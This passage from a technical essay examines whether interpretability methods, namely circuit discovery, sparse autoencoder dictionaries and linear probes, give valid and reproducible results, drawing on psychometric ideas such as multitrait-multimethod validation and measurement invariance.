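An overlap far above chance doesn't show that two methods have found the circuit for a particular behaviour. Both might tend to select heads with large outputs, for instance, and return much the same list for any behaviour. Psychologists had already met this problem with personality tests. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that every test score reflects both the trait being tested and the method used. To separate the two, researchers have to measure several traits by several methods and compare every pair of results.

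Convergent validity means that different methods agree about the same trait, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too much. Campbell and Fiske required measures of one trait by different methods to agree more than measures of different traits by different methods. They also wanted them to agree more than measures of different traits by the same method, which was harder to achieve. Their last criterion was that the traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them.

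They found few published studies that passed. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy, and the honesty ratings at only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The ratings evidently reflected how children rate their classmates much more than they reflected either trait.

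The same table works for circuits, with behaviours in place of traits and overlaps in place of correlations. Suppose researchers use both patching and gradients to look for each of two circuits in one network. One circuit completes indirect-object sentences, and the other completes a sentence that mentions a year with a later year.

| Invented overlaps | Patching, names | Patching, years | Gradients, names |
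|---|---|---|---|
| **Patching, years** | 0.60 | | |
| **Gradients, names** | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| **Gradients, years** | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The two methods' lists for the names circuit have an overlap of 0.55, compared with 0.09 by chance. Their lists overlap almost as much, at 0.50 or 0.51, when the methods target different circuits. Targeting the same circuit therefore adds only about 0.04, so the 0.55 is weak evidence about either circuit. Patching's own lists for names and years overlap even more, at 0.60. The 0.55 would have been good evidence if all the overlaps between different circuits had been about 0.15.

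The network might really use many of the same heads for both behaviours, and the table can't rule this out. Campbell and Fiske likewise acknowledge that when different traits measured by different methods are correlated, the traits may be related or the methods may have something in common. In a test from the 1930s, three measures of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with ordinary intelligence tests of the same format. Campbell and Fiske concluded that the data failed to establish social intelligence as a separate ability. Similarly, if no method can tell the names circuit from the years circuit, there may not be two circuits. Researchers could test this by adding a behaviour that should need quite different heads, or by disabling the heads selected only for names and checking whether the model can still do years.

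### When two methods count as one

The matrix is most useful when the methods are independent, which Campbell and Fiske treat as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods, such as the same test taken twice, shows reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Most pairs of methods are somewhere in between.

Circuit searches often share assumptions. Two searches that replace excluded heads with the same averages will both overlook any information the averages retain. If they agree, that shows the result doesn't depend on how each search ranks the heads, but it doesn't show that the averages were a good choice. Similarly, Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the blocks between attention layers, so we can learn little from their circuit about what those blocks do. A second search limited to attention heads couldn't correct this, even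 if it found the same heads.

One method's results may also influence another's. Suppose researchers use patching to shortlist 40 heads and then to select 26 of them, and to save time they let the gradient method choose its 24 from the same shortlist. Random choices from the shortlist would share 26 × 24 / 40 = 15.6 heads on average, an overlap of about 0.45. An overlap of 0.67 is weaker evidence of agreement when chance alone would give 0.45 than when it would give 0.09. Likewise, a developer who adjusts a new search until it recovers the 26 published heads can't cite the match as confirmation of the search or the published circuit.

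Language models that do interpretability research make this kind of dependence harder to see. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit. The answer mentions "canonical heads" from earlier work and credits that work to Anthropic, although the researchers were at Redwood Research and Berkeley. If such a model is asked to find the circuit by experiment and names the published heads, it may have taken them from its training text. A fairer test would use a circuit that nobody has described in print.

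### One method, different sentences

Before comparing two methods, researchers need to know how much each one's results vary between runs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for a widely used family of methods. These methods score each connection by the effect of patching it, average the scores over many sentences, and keep the most important connections.

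Some of the variation comes from the network. In GPT-2 Small, a typical connection's exact score varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average. Exact scores take too long to calculate for larger models, so most searches estimate them from gradients. With those estimates, the variation was often larger than the average.

The researchers then drew 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing sentences to repeat, and ran the whole search on each. This procedure, called bootstrapping, simulates the chance differences between datasets. They compared every pair of resulting circuits for three tasks: identifying the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and continuing with a later year.

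| Average overlap between bootstrap circuits | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight results reaches it. Chance explains little of the remaining agreement, because GPT-2 Small has 32,491 possible connections and two random lists of 30 would share an average of 0.03 connections.

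Bootstrapping may make the circuits look less stable than they are, because each new dataset repeats some sentences and omits more than a third of the original ones. When the researchers generated fresh datasets or paraphrased the sentences, the average overlap was about 0.8. They also searched for the later-year circuit in GPT-2 Small under many settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit, and the most common one appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. The circuits may share a stable core of connections while the others vary. Jaccard overlap would not show this because it counts every connection equally.

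Changing the settings sometimes produced a very different circuit. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one search returned 28 connections. Another used the same gradient method but took the median score instead of the sum and replaced values differently, and it returned 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared only 3 connections, yet they were almost equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs.

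For the indirect-object task in the same model, two versions of the method found circuits of 6 and 9 connections, with only 1 in common. But each circuit disagreed with the model on 69% of inputs, so neither explained the behaviour well. The small overlap between them is therefore weaker evidence against circuits in general than the later-year result is.

### How many perfect circuits can one network have?

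Larger datasets and better estimates should remove some of this variation. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability in a method from a lack of identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the data and assumptions determine one answer, apart from differences that don't matter. If several circuits meet the criteria equally well, even unlimited data won't make the methods agree.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested identifiability in networks small enough to try every possible circuit. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The researchers ran each part of the network on its own and called it a perfect circuit if it got every answer right. They found 85 perfect circuits.

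They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). To treat the neuron as a gate, someone has to choose where "off" ends and "on" begins:

- With a cut-off of 0.2, the neuron is on for every input except (0, 0), so it computes OR.
- With a cut-off of 0.6, it copies the first input.
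- With a cut-off of 1.1, it is on only for (1, 1), so it computes AND.

An interpretation counts only if the later neurons can also be read as gates that work on these values. Even with that restriction, the perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 in total.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons whose values could stand for its intermediate steps. They required every swap of those values to change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. They tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Each match had to assign fixed groups of neurons to the steps, a much stricter rule than the flexible maps Sutter and colleagues used to align almost any network with any algorithm.

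Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network to compute more functions at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, possibly because it left less spare capacity.

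These counts may overstate the problem. A perfect circuit didn't have to be minimal, so some of the 85 presumably differ only by a connection that has no effect. The counts also don't show how much the circuits overlap. And a language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same components, which may rule out many alternatives. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but that network is still far simpler than a language model. They reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

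The experiments affect how to interpret the overlap between two methods' circuits, whether or not an explanation has to be unique. If a network has many perfect circuits, two methods can find different ones without either being wrong. They can also agree because both select for small circuits, even though larger ones fit equally well.

### Heads, connections and ties

Whether methods find the same circuit also depends on what researchers compare. Sheng and Fu studied this with tasks whose rules they controlled. They trained transformers to read a goal and the available assumptions, then predict the next command in a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If the goal is "*p* and *q*" and the model has proofs of *p*, *q* and an irrelevant statement *d*, the correct command combines the proofs of *p* and *q*. Four tasks like this need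 a single rule. Five others, such as proving "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" with no proof of *r*, need several.

They extracted three kinds of circuit from these models:

- The core circuit is a compact set of parts that preserves the model's predictions when averages replace everything else.
- The extended support graph is found in a similar way but also includes the parts that read, write and route information around the core.
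- The fixed-loss pruning graph ranks the parts by importance and keeps the smallest tested number that holds the prediction error below a set limit.

The main comparison was between two trained networks, not two methods on one network. One was dense, and the other was trained with 75% of its weights held at zero. For each task, the researchers listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in each network's extracted circuit. The lists overlapped by 0.666 on examples that both networks solved and 0.554 on near misses. The researchers then grouped the connections by layer, the kinds of components they joined and their relation to the single-rule circuits, and compared the top ten groups. Those overlapped by only 0.163 and 0.142, close to the 0.155 and 0.137 expected from random draws that favour high-scoring groups.

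The overlap between heads depended on how the software broke ties, so it is weak evidence that the two networks use the same heads but connect them differently. Many heads had equal numbers of connections, and the software took tied heads in numerical order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028 and 0.027, although the circuits and scores did not change.

This effect can be large. Suppose the same 200 heads tie for first place in both networks. Taking the first ten in numerical order gives identical lists and an overlap of 1. Choosing ten of the 200 at random for each network gives lists that share half a head on average, an overlap of about 0.03. Neither number is a good description of two networks that have the same 200 heads at the top. The low score results from choosing arbitrarily among tied heads, so it isn't evidence that the networks use different heads.

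Correcting for chance wouldn't have exposed the problem. In one of Sheng and Fu's checks, random lists drawn from the heads that had appeared in any top ten overlapped by only 0.199, so the two lists' overlap of 0.666 looked highly significant. The lists were far from random, but their overlap largely reflected the numbering of the heads.

A supplementary experiment compares methods on one network more directly. Sheng and Fu disabled each of the 1,024 heads in turn and noted which 100 had the largest effect on each task. The connection counts had selected 90 heads over the nine tasks, counting repeats. Of these, 31 were among the top 100 in the dense network and 46 in the sparse one, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The connection counts therefore carry some information about which heads matter, but most of the heads they selected in the dense network were outside the top 100. The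 real advantage over chance may also be smaller, because the selected heads were concentrated in a few layers and the random heads came from all of them.

Repeating the extraction on the same network produced overlaps of 0.78 to 0.80 between groups of connections. This was 0.17 or 0.18 above chance for the dense network, but only 0.03 or 0.04 above chance for the sparse one. High overlap alone doesn't show that the extraction is reliable, because chance overlap can also be high when there are few groups to choose from. For example, if a circuit has only 12 groups of connections, two random lists of ten will overlap by about 0.71.

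The relative sizes of the circuits were more stable. The researchers gave a final round of reinforcement learning to models previously trained on all the tasks, on single-rule proofs only, or on multi-rule proofs only. They ranked these three groups by the fraction of available parts in their circuits. Two extractions of the core circuit gave the same ranking. For the other two kinds of circuit, treating the query and key parts of an attention head (which together determine where it attends) as one item or two did not change the ranking. The fractions differed by at most 0.024 at the main error limit. A much stricter limit changed the ranking for the pruning graph, but both ways of treating the heads still gave the same ranking.

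Stable sizes can support the claim that one kind of training leads to smaller circuits, but they don't show that the extractions found the same parts. Two independently chosen random halves of a network are the same size, but their intersection is only about a third of their union.

To test what some of the parts do, Sheng and Fu also took the parts of each multi-rule core circuit that were missing from the related single-rule circuits and replaced their activations with averages. In the sparse network, accuracy fell on all five multi-rule tasks, from 97.5% to 29.5% in the most extreme case, while accuracy on the related single-rule tasks stayed at 99.5% or above. This is discriminant evidence of a kind that overlap can't provide, because it shows that the parts matter for the multi-rule tasks but not for the single-rule ones. In the dense network, however, the same procedure left accuracy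 on three of the five multi-rule tasks almost unchanged.

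## Testing whether sparse autoencoders recover the same features

Each sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of features, whereas researchers searching for a circuit all choose from the same connections, even if they disagree about which ones matter. To test whether two dictionaries contain the same features, researchers have to decide what counts as a feature and when two features are the same.

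### Four ways to count

Joshi and colleagues distinguish four things that interpretability researchers call features: individual neurons (often the meaning in early work), linear directions, dictionary elements (now the most common meaning), and components of circuits. They use the word for any subspace of the space of activations, such as a line or a plane, and treat whether that subspace means anything as a separate question.

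Suppose one layer of a small network has four neurons and encodes coloured shapes. The first two neurons encode the colour, with red, green and blue as directions 120 degrees apart. The other two encode the shape, which is a circle, square or triangle, in the same way. Each activation is the sum of one colour direction and one shape direction.

| What counts as a feature | Number in this layer |
|---|---|
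| Neuron | 4 |
| Direction for a single colour or shape | 6 |
| Element of a dictionary with an entry for each combination, such as "blue square" | 9 |
| Component, from that dictionary, of a circuit that reports whether the shape is red | 3 |

If any subspace is a feature, there are infinitely many. All these counts correctly describe the same layer, so it has no definite number of features until someone defines "feature". The contrast between six and nine comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which credits the example to the researcher Lewis Smith.

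### Why the autoencoder may prefer nine

In symbols, an SAE's approximation of an activation x is

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of dictionary feature i, fᵢ is its strength, which can't be negative, and b is a constant. In the standard design, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

Researchers choose λ, which sets the trade-off between lower error and a smaller penalty. They also fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

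In the invented layer, the activation for a blue square is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and shape, reconstructs it perfectly using "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination of colour and shape, also reconstructs it perfectly, using only "blue square" at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The objective is therefore lower for the nine combinations, even though this network encodes colour and shape separately.

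Dictionary size and λ are thus settings of the instrument that can change what it finds. TopK SAEs have no λ, but researchers must choose k, the number of features active at a time. The random seed is another setting, and it determines the SAE's starting values. The objective has many local optima, solutions that no small adjustment improves, and different starting values can lead to different optima. A low value of the objective doesn't guarantee a unique solution either, because several sparse dictionaries can score about equally well, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

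The random seed used to train a sparse autoencoder should not affect which features it finds, just as the type of glass in Regnault's thermometers should not affect the temperature they show. It is harder to judge whether dictionary size should matter, because a larger dictionary might show real detail that a smaller one misses, or might only divide the same information differently.

### Matching two dictionaries

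Two identical dictionaries may list their features in different orders, so researchers compare directions instead of positions in the list. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 for directions that are the same and 0 for perpendicular ones. Suppose two runs learn three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
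| **A2** | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| **A3** | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

If we match each feature in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B, A1 and A2 both get B1. One-to-one assignment uses each feature only once and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm can find efficiently. Here the best pairs are A1 with B2, A2 with B1, and A3 with B3, for a total of 0.75 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.25.

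The share of features in common then depends on the cosine threshold. It is 100% at 0.5, 67% at 0.7 and 33% at 0.8. Most studies use 0.7, far above what two random directions would reach in a space with hundreds of dimensions. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are still about 46 degrees apart, so they are not close to identical.

### Different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on activations from one layer of Pythia 160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed. Each feature has one direction that the SAE uses to detect it and another that it uses to rebuild the activation. They counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a similarity of at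 least 0.7.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the share was 30%. The overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for those with more features active at once, and it rose with longer training.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, but about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight. So if the first invented team finds no truth feature in a single SAE, it should train several more before concluding anything.

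In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each feature reappears. Each SAE had 16,384 features, and a feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the model, the part of the network and the dictionary size were different, and the test compared only the directions that reconstruct the activation.

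The average also hides large differences between features. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing stable features harmed GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio to compensate for unstable features being active less often.

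They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of stable features fell sharply across a wide range of thresholds. The SAEs' description scores could still be high, as Heap and colleagues had found for other random networks. Stability is therefore better evidence than a high description score that a feature reflects something the model learned.

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and Flint (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. The best single predictor was the number of other dictionary features pointing in similar directions. Features with more such neighbours were more likely to recur. Part of this effect could come from the matching rule. If other runs also have many features in the same region, a feature there has more chances to match one above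 the threshold, whether or not the two are the same feature.

### Is disagreement between runs avoidable?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) that researchers have been too pessimistic about feature consistency. They report a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. Consistent features would let researchers reuse one another's descriptions instead of starting again with every dictionary.

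That figure is the average cosine similarity after one-to-one assignment, whereas the 30% for Llama is the share of pairs above a threshold, so the two aren't comparable. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, all the features would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would still be 0.80, but only 60% of the features would count as shared.

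Song and colleagues planted 16 known features in eight-dimensional artificial data, with at most three active in any example. TopK SAEs recovered the planted features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard ReLU design. In real models, however, Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. The results may differ because Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAE the correct number of features and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real model.

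They support the experiment with a theorem that two dictionaries must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their features, if both reconstruct a suitable set of examples perfectly with k active features. Both dictionaries must also give every combination of k features a distinct result. The theorem guarantees that a suitable set exists with

k × (number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary)²

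examples. For 16 features with three active, this is 3 × 560² = 940,800. For Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, with 16,384 features and 64 active, it is roughly 10³⁶³. Fewer examples can be enough, since the artificial experiment used only 50,000, but the theorem gives no assurance about dictionaries trained on a real model, which also never reconstruct it perfectly.

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several sparse autoencoder designs on the same layer of GPT-2. Among them, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active features.

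| Design | Average features active | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The more consistent designs also reconstructed the activations less accurately, so choosing an SAE for consistency alone could lose information. Even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the features are correct. In the coloured-shape example, every run could find the same nine combinations even though the network encodes colour and shape separately. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) treats agreement between runs as a prerequisite for recovering any true features.

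### Different sizes

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of dictionary size by training eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features each. When they compared dictionaries of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. But 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary had no such counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had similarities of about 0.3.

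To test whether the unmatched features contained new information, Leask and colleagues added features from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error, a procedure they call stitching. Features without a close counterpart tended to reduce the error, and adding all of them reduced it by almost 10%, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. Features with a close counterpart tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then included the same information twice.

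Stitching also gives a reason to set the threshold at the similarity where adding a feature stops helping. This was about 0.7 for GPT-2 but about 0.4 for a pair of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, so using 0.7 for every model could make some pairs of dictionaries look more different than they are.

Larger dictionaries did more than add missing features, so researchers may not be able to complete the list by training a large enough SAE. Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions in one dictionary. It had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. For example, the meta-SAE broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity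 and words starting with a capital E.

A language model given only the descriptions of these parts picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation among the directions, and it would probably find some approximate decomposition of almost any large set of directions. Many of the parts also resemble features in smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which is a better reason to take them seriously. The parts aren't necessarily more fundamental than the Einstein feature, but the result shows that a larger dictionary doesn't always contain more basic features.

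### When the subspace recurs but the features don't

Two runs can also have no features in common even though their features span the same subspace of the activations. Suppose run A learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and run B learns (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors, so both span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between a direction in A and one in B is 2/3, so the runs share no features if a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, and all three if it requires 0.65.

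If the activations are spread evenly in every direction within this space, the two dictionaries will also do equally well on reconstruction and sparsity. The seed then determines which directions the SAE learns. The space may be a real property of the model even if neither set of directions is.

Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence of this in GPT-2. The unstable features in one run occupied a region with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the activation space, compared with about 80% for stable features. The region's main directions also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. But a random direction would have around 60% of its squared length inside a subspace with 60% of the dimensions, so finding the same region again is much less specific than finding the same feature.

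Gerasimov and colleagues then tested whether crowding many features into a small subspace makes them unstable. They used artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, confining 20 of the features to a single plane and leaving the other 80 unrestricted. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover the plane. This shows that crowding can make features unstable, but Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

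Other properties can also be stable when individual features are not. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics, and trained three SAEs on each network. When features were matched one-to-one across the SAEs, their average similarity was only about 0.35. But a measure of how localised the causal effects were remained stable when the networks themselves were retrained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. An SAE can therefore support a claim about a subspace or an overall causal pattern without supporting a claim about an individual feature.

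### Does a network have a definite set of features?

According to Leask and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and other researchers at Anthropic conjectured in 2023 that a sufficiently large dictionary might identify a model's "true features". If so, someone could list all of them and check for anything dangerous. Paulo and Belrose quote the hope that this might one day establish that "a model will never lie".

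The conjecture fits the results from GPT-2, where about half of the dictionary features reappeared in nearly every run and carried most of the information relevant to the model's predictions. It also fits the finding that few features were stable in a random network. The results on dictionary size are harder to reconcile with it, because larger dictionaries were less consistent across seeds and contained more composite features. Longer training didn't remove the inconsistency either, as the share of unstable features in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

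Supporters can reply that these are faults in the SAEs. In the artificial experiment, the SAEs failed to recover 20 of the 100 true features, so disagreement between runs doesn't show that there is no definite set of features. Better methods may also recover more of that set. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained new SAEs starting from them. These SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones. But the additional training made some features less stable, which suggests that directions that seldom recur can still help with reconstruction.

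If supporters blame every failure on the instrument, though, no result could count against the conjecture. They could make it testable by predicting that some better training objective will produce the same features across seeds, and that its dictionaries will stop gaining new features beyond a certain size.

Paulo and Belrose cite Lewis Smith's point that anyone who hopes to list every feature must assume there is a unique, objective way to divide a network into features. Smith and others doubt that there is one. Many concepts have no obvious smallest part. "Dog" could be a single feature, a group of breeds, or a combination of properties such as "animal" and "pet". A network may also follow a rule without any state that stands for it, much as a pocket calculator adds without storing a statement of how addition works.

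This doubt explains why a larger dictionary can both split features and combine them, and why no size is clearly the right one. The stable half of GPT-2's features is harder to reconcile with it. All 96 runs used the same data, objective and design, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions. But SAEs trained the same way on a random network did not agree, so the trained network must contribute something. A network could well have many definite features without consisting entirely of them.

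Others treat a dictionary as a useful description and leave the question of true features open. Paulo and Belrose call it a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds and describing the features as one valid approximate decomposition. On this view, a six-entry and a nine-entry dictionary can both be accurate. The view also fits a result from Leask and colleagues, who tested how well a single dictionary feature predicts a label on eight datasets and found that the effect of dictionary size varied between them.

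On its own, this approach doesn't explain why some features recur and others don't. A feature's usefulness can also be limited to particular tasks or inputs. Joshi and colleagues cite SAE-based probes that failed when the inputs changed, and argue that success on one task supports a wider claim only if it rules out other explanations that predict success on that task but failure elsewhere.

Treating dictionaries as useful descriptions also means giving up the original safety proposal, at least for now. An entry that tracks deception could be useful in a monitor if it works on new cases, even if other runs don't find it. But finding no such entry, even in nine dictionaries, would be weak evidence of safety, because a state that tracks deception might rarely be active, and in GPT-2 the features that seldom recurred across runs were, on average, active less often.

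## Testing whether a measure keeps its meaning across tasks and models

Anyone who monitors a network through its internal states has to choose a threshold score for raising an alarm. They usually set it using one set of inputs and one version of the model, then apply it to other inputs and later versions, where the same score may mean something else. Psychologists have the same problem when they give one questionnaire in two countries, and they have worked out which comparisons are still legitimate when an instrument behaves differently in different groups.

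### Loadings and intercepts

The standard psychometric model treats a score as the sum of three parts:

x = τ + Λη + ε

Here x is the observed score and η is the latent variable, the unobserved quantity that is supposed to explain it. The loading Λ is how much the score rises when η rises by one unit, the intercept τ is the expected score when η is zero, and ε is error. If a test has several items, each has its own loading and intercept. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the latent variable is a person's attitude to immigration and the groups are Germany and the United States. The items are three survey questions about whether a country should welcome immigrants, support them on arrival and encourage them to come.

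Measurement invariance comes in levels, and each level adds a condition to the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure the latent variable | Nothing between groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within each group, and associations such as how attitude changes with age |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average levels of the latent variable |

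Some researchers add a level called strict invariance, which also requires equal error variances, but it doesn't allow any further comparisons of this kind. No level requires the groups to have equal scores. Germans and Americans may have quite different attitudes. If scalar invariance holds, a difference in their average scores reflects the difference in attitude.

Suppose two language models register a sentence as true to the same degree, η = 1. The loading is also 1 in both models, but the intercept is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Ignoring error, the scores are 0 + 1 × 1 = 1.0 and 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 1.5. If we set the threshold at 1.2, we would wrongly conclude that only the second model registers the sentence as true.

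If the loadings are equal, differences between scores can still be compared across models. If η is 0.4 in both models for another sentence, the scores are 0.4 and 0.9. The two sentences' scores then differ by 0.6 in each model, because the intercepts cancel. If the second model's loading were 2, its scores would be 2.5 and 1.3. The difference would be 1.2, and the second model would seem to distinguish the sentences twice as sharply as the first.

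With only one item, we can't tell which part of the equation has changed. A score of 1.5 could come from an intercept of 0.5 and a latent value of 1, or from an intercept of 0 and a latent value of 1.5. Suppose there are three items, all with loadings of 1. In one group each item averages 1.0, and in the other the first item averages 1.5 while the other two still average 1.0. The simplest explanation is that the latent averages are equal and the first item's intercept is 0.5 higher in the second group. But the latent average could also be 0.5 higher in that group, with the intercepts of the other two items 0.5 lower. A statistical method called alignment selects the first explanation by assuming that most loadings and intercepts are the same across groups. If all three intercepts had risen by 0.5, we couldn't distinguish that change from a real difference in the latent variable.

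To test a level of invariance, researchers usually fit the model without the condition that level adds, then add the condition and check whether the fit becomes noticeably worse. Leitgöb and colleagues report that survey data rarely pass the full test. Some researchers accept partial invariance, in which only two items need equal loadings and intercepts. Studies differ on whether this is enough.

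### What corresponds to a group or an item?

When the claim is that a model represents truth, each sentence corresponds to a person taking the test. The groups are topics, ways of wording the prompt, or different models. The items are several readouts that should all detect truth, such as probes trained on different examples, and their outputs are the scores. The latent variable is how strongly the model represents the sentence as true, if it does so at all.

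The same model can apply to circuits. *F07 — Measurement Invariance*, a project page on evaluating circuits, asks whether a faithfulness of 0.85 means the same for the indirect-object task as for verb agreement, since one task's prompts may make high scores easier to get. It suggests checking whether the measure ranks circuits in the same order on each task, and treats a rank correlation above 0.9 as strong invariance. But three circuits could score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on one task and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on another. The rank correlation would be 1 even though every circuit scores 0.2 higher on the second task, and it wouldn't show whether the circuits are better there or the task is easier.

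The analogy with questionnaires is weakest when the groups are separately trained models. Researchers can ask every person the same question, but a probe's weights apply to one model's activations, and the twelfth entry in those activations may be unrelated to the twelfth entry in another model's. Researchers therefore have to train a separate probe for the second model, which is a new instrument. If the second model is just the first with a small amount of further training, its activations may be similar enough to try the original probe.

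Factor models also usually assume that the items' errors are independent given the latent variable. Two probes applied to the same activations share much of their noise, so their scores may agree even if there is no common truth variable. Researchers testing probes know which sentences are true, an advantage psychologists lack when they measure attitudes, but the model may not represent a true sentence as true. If a probe's scores for true and false sentences differ less for obscure cities than for famous ones, its loading may be lower for obscure cities, or the model may encode less information about them.

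### A direction that reverses with "not"

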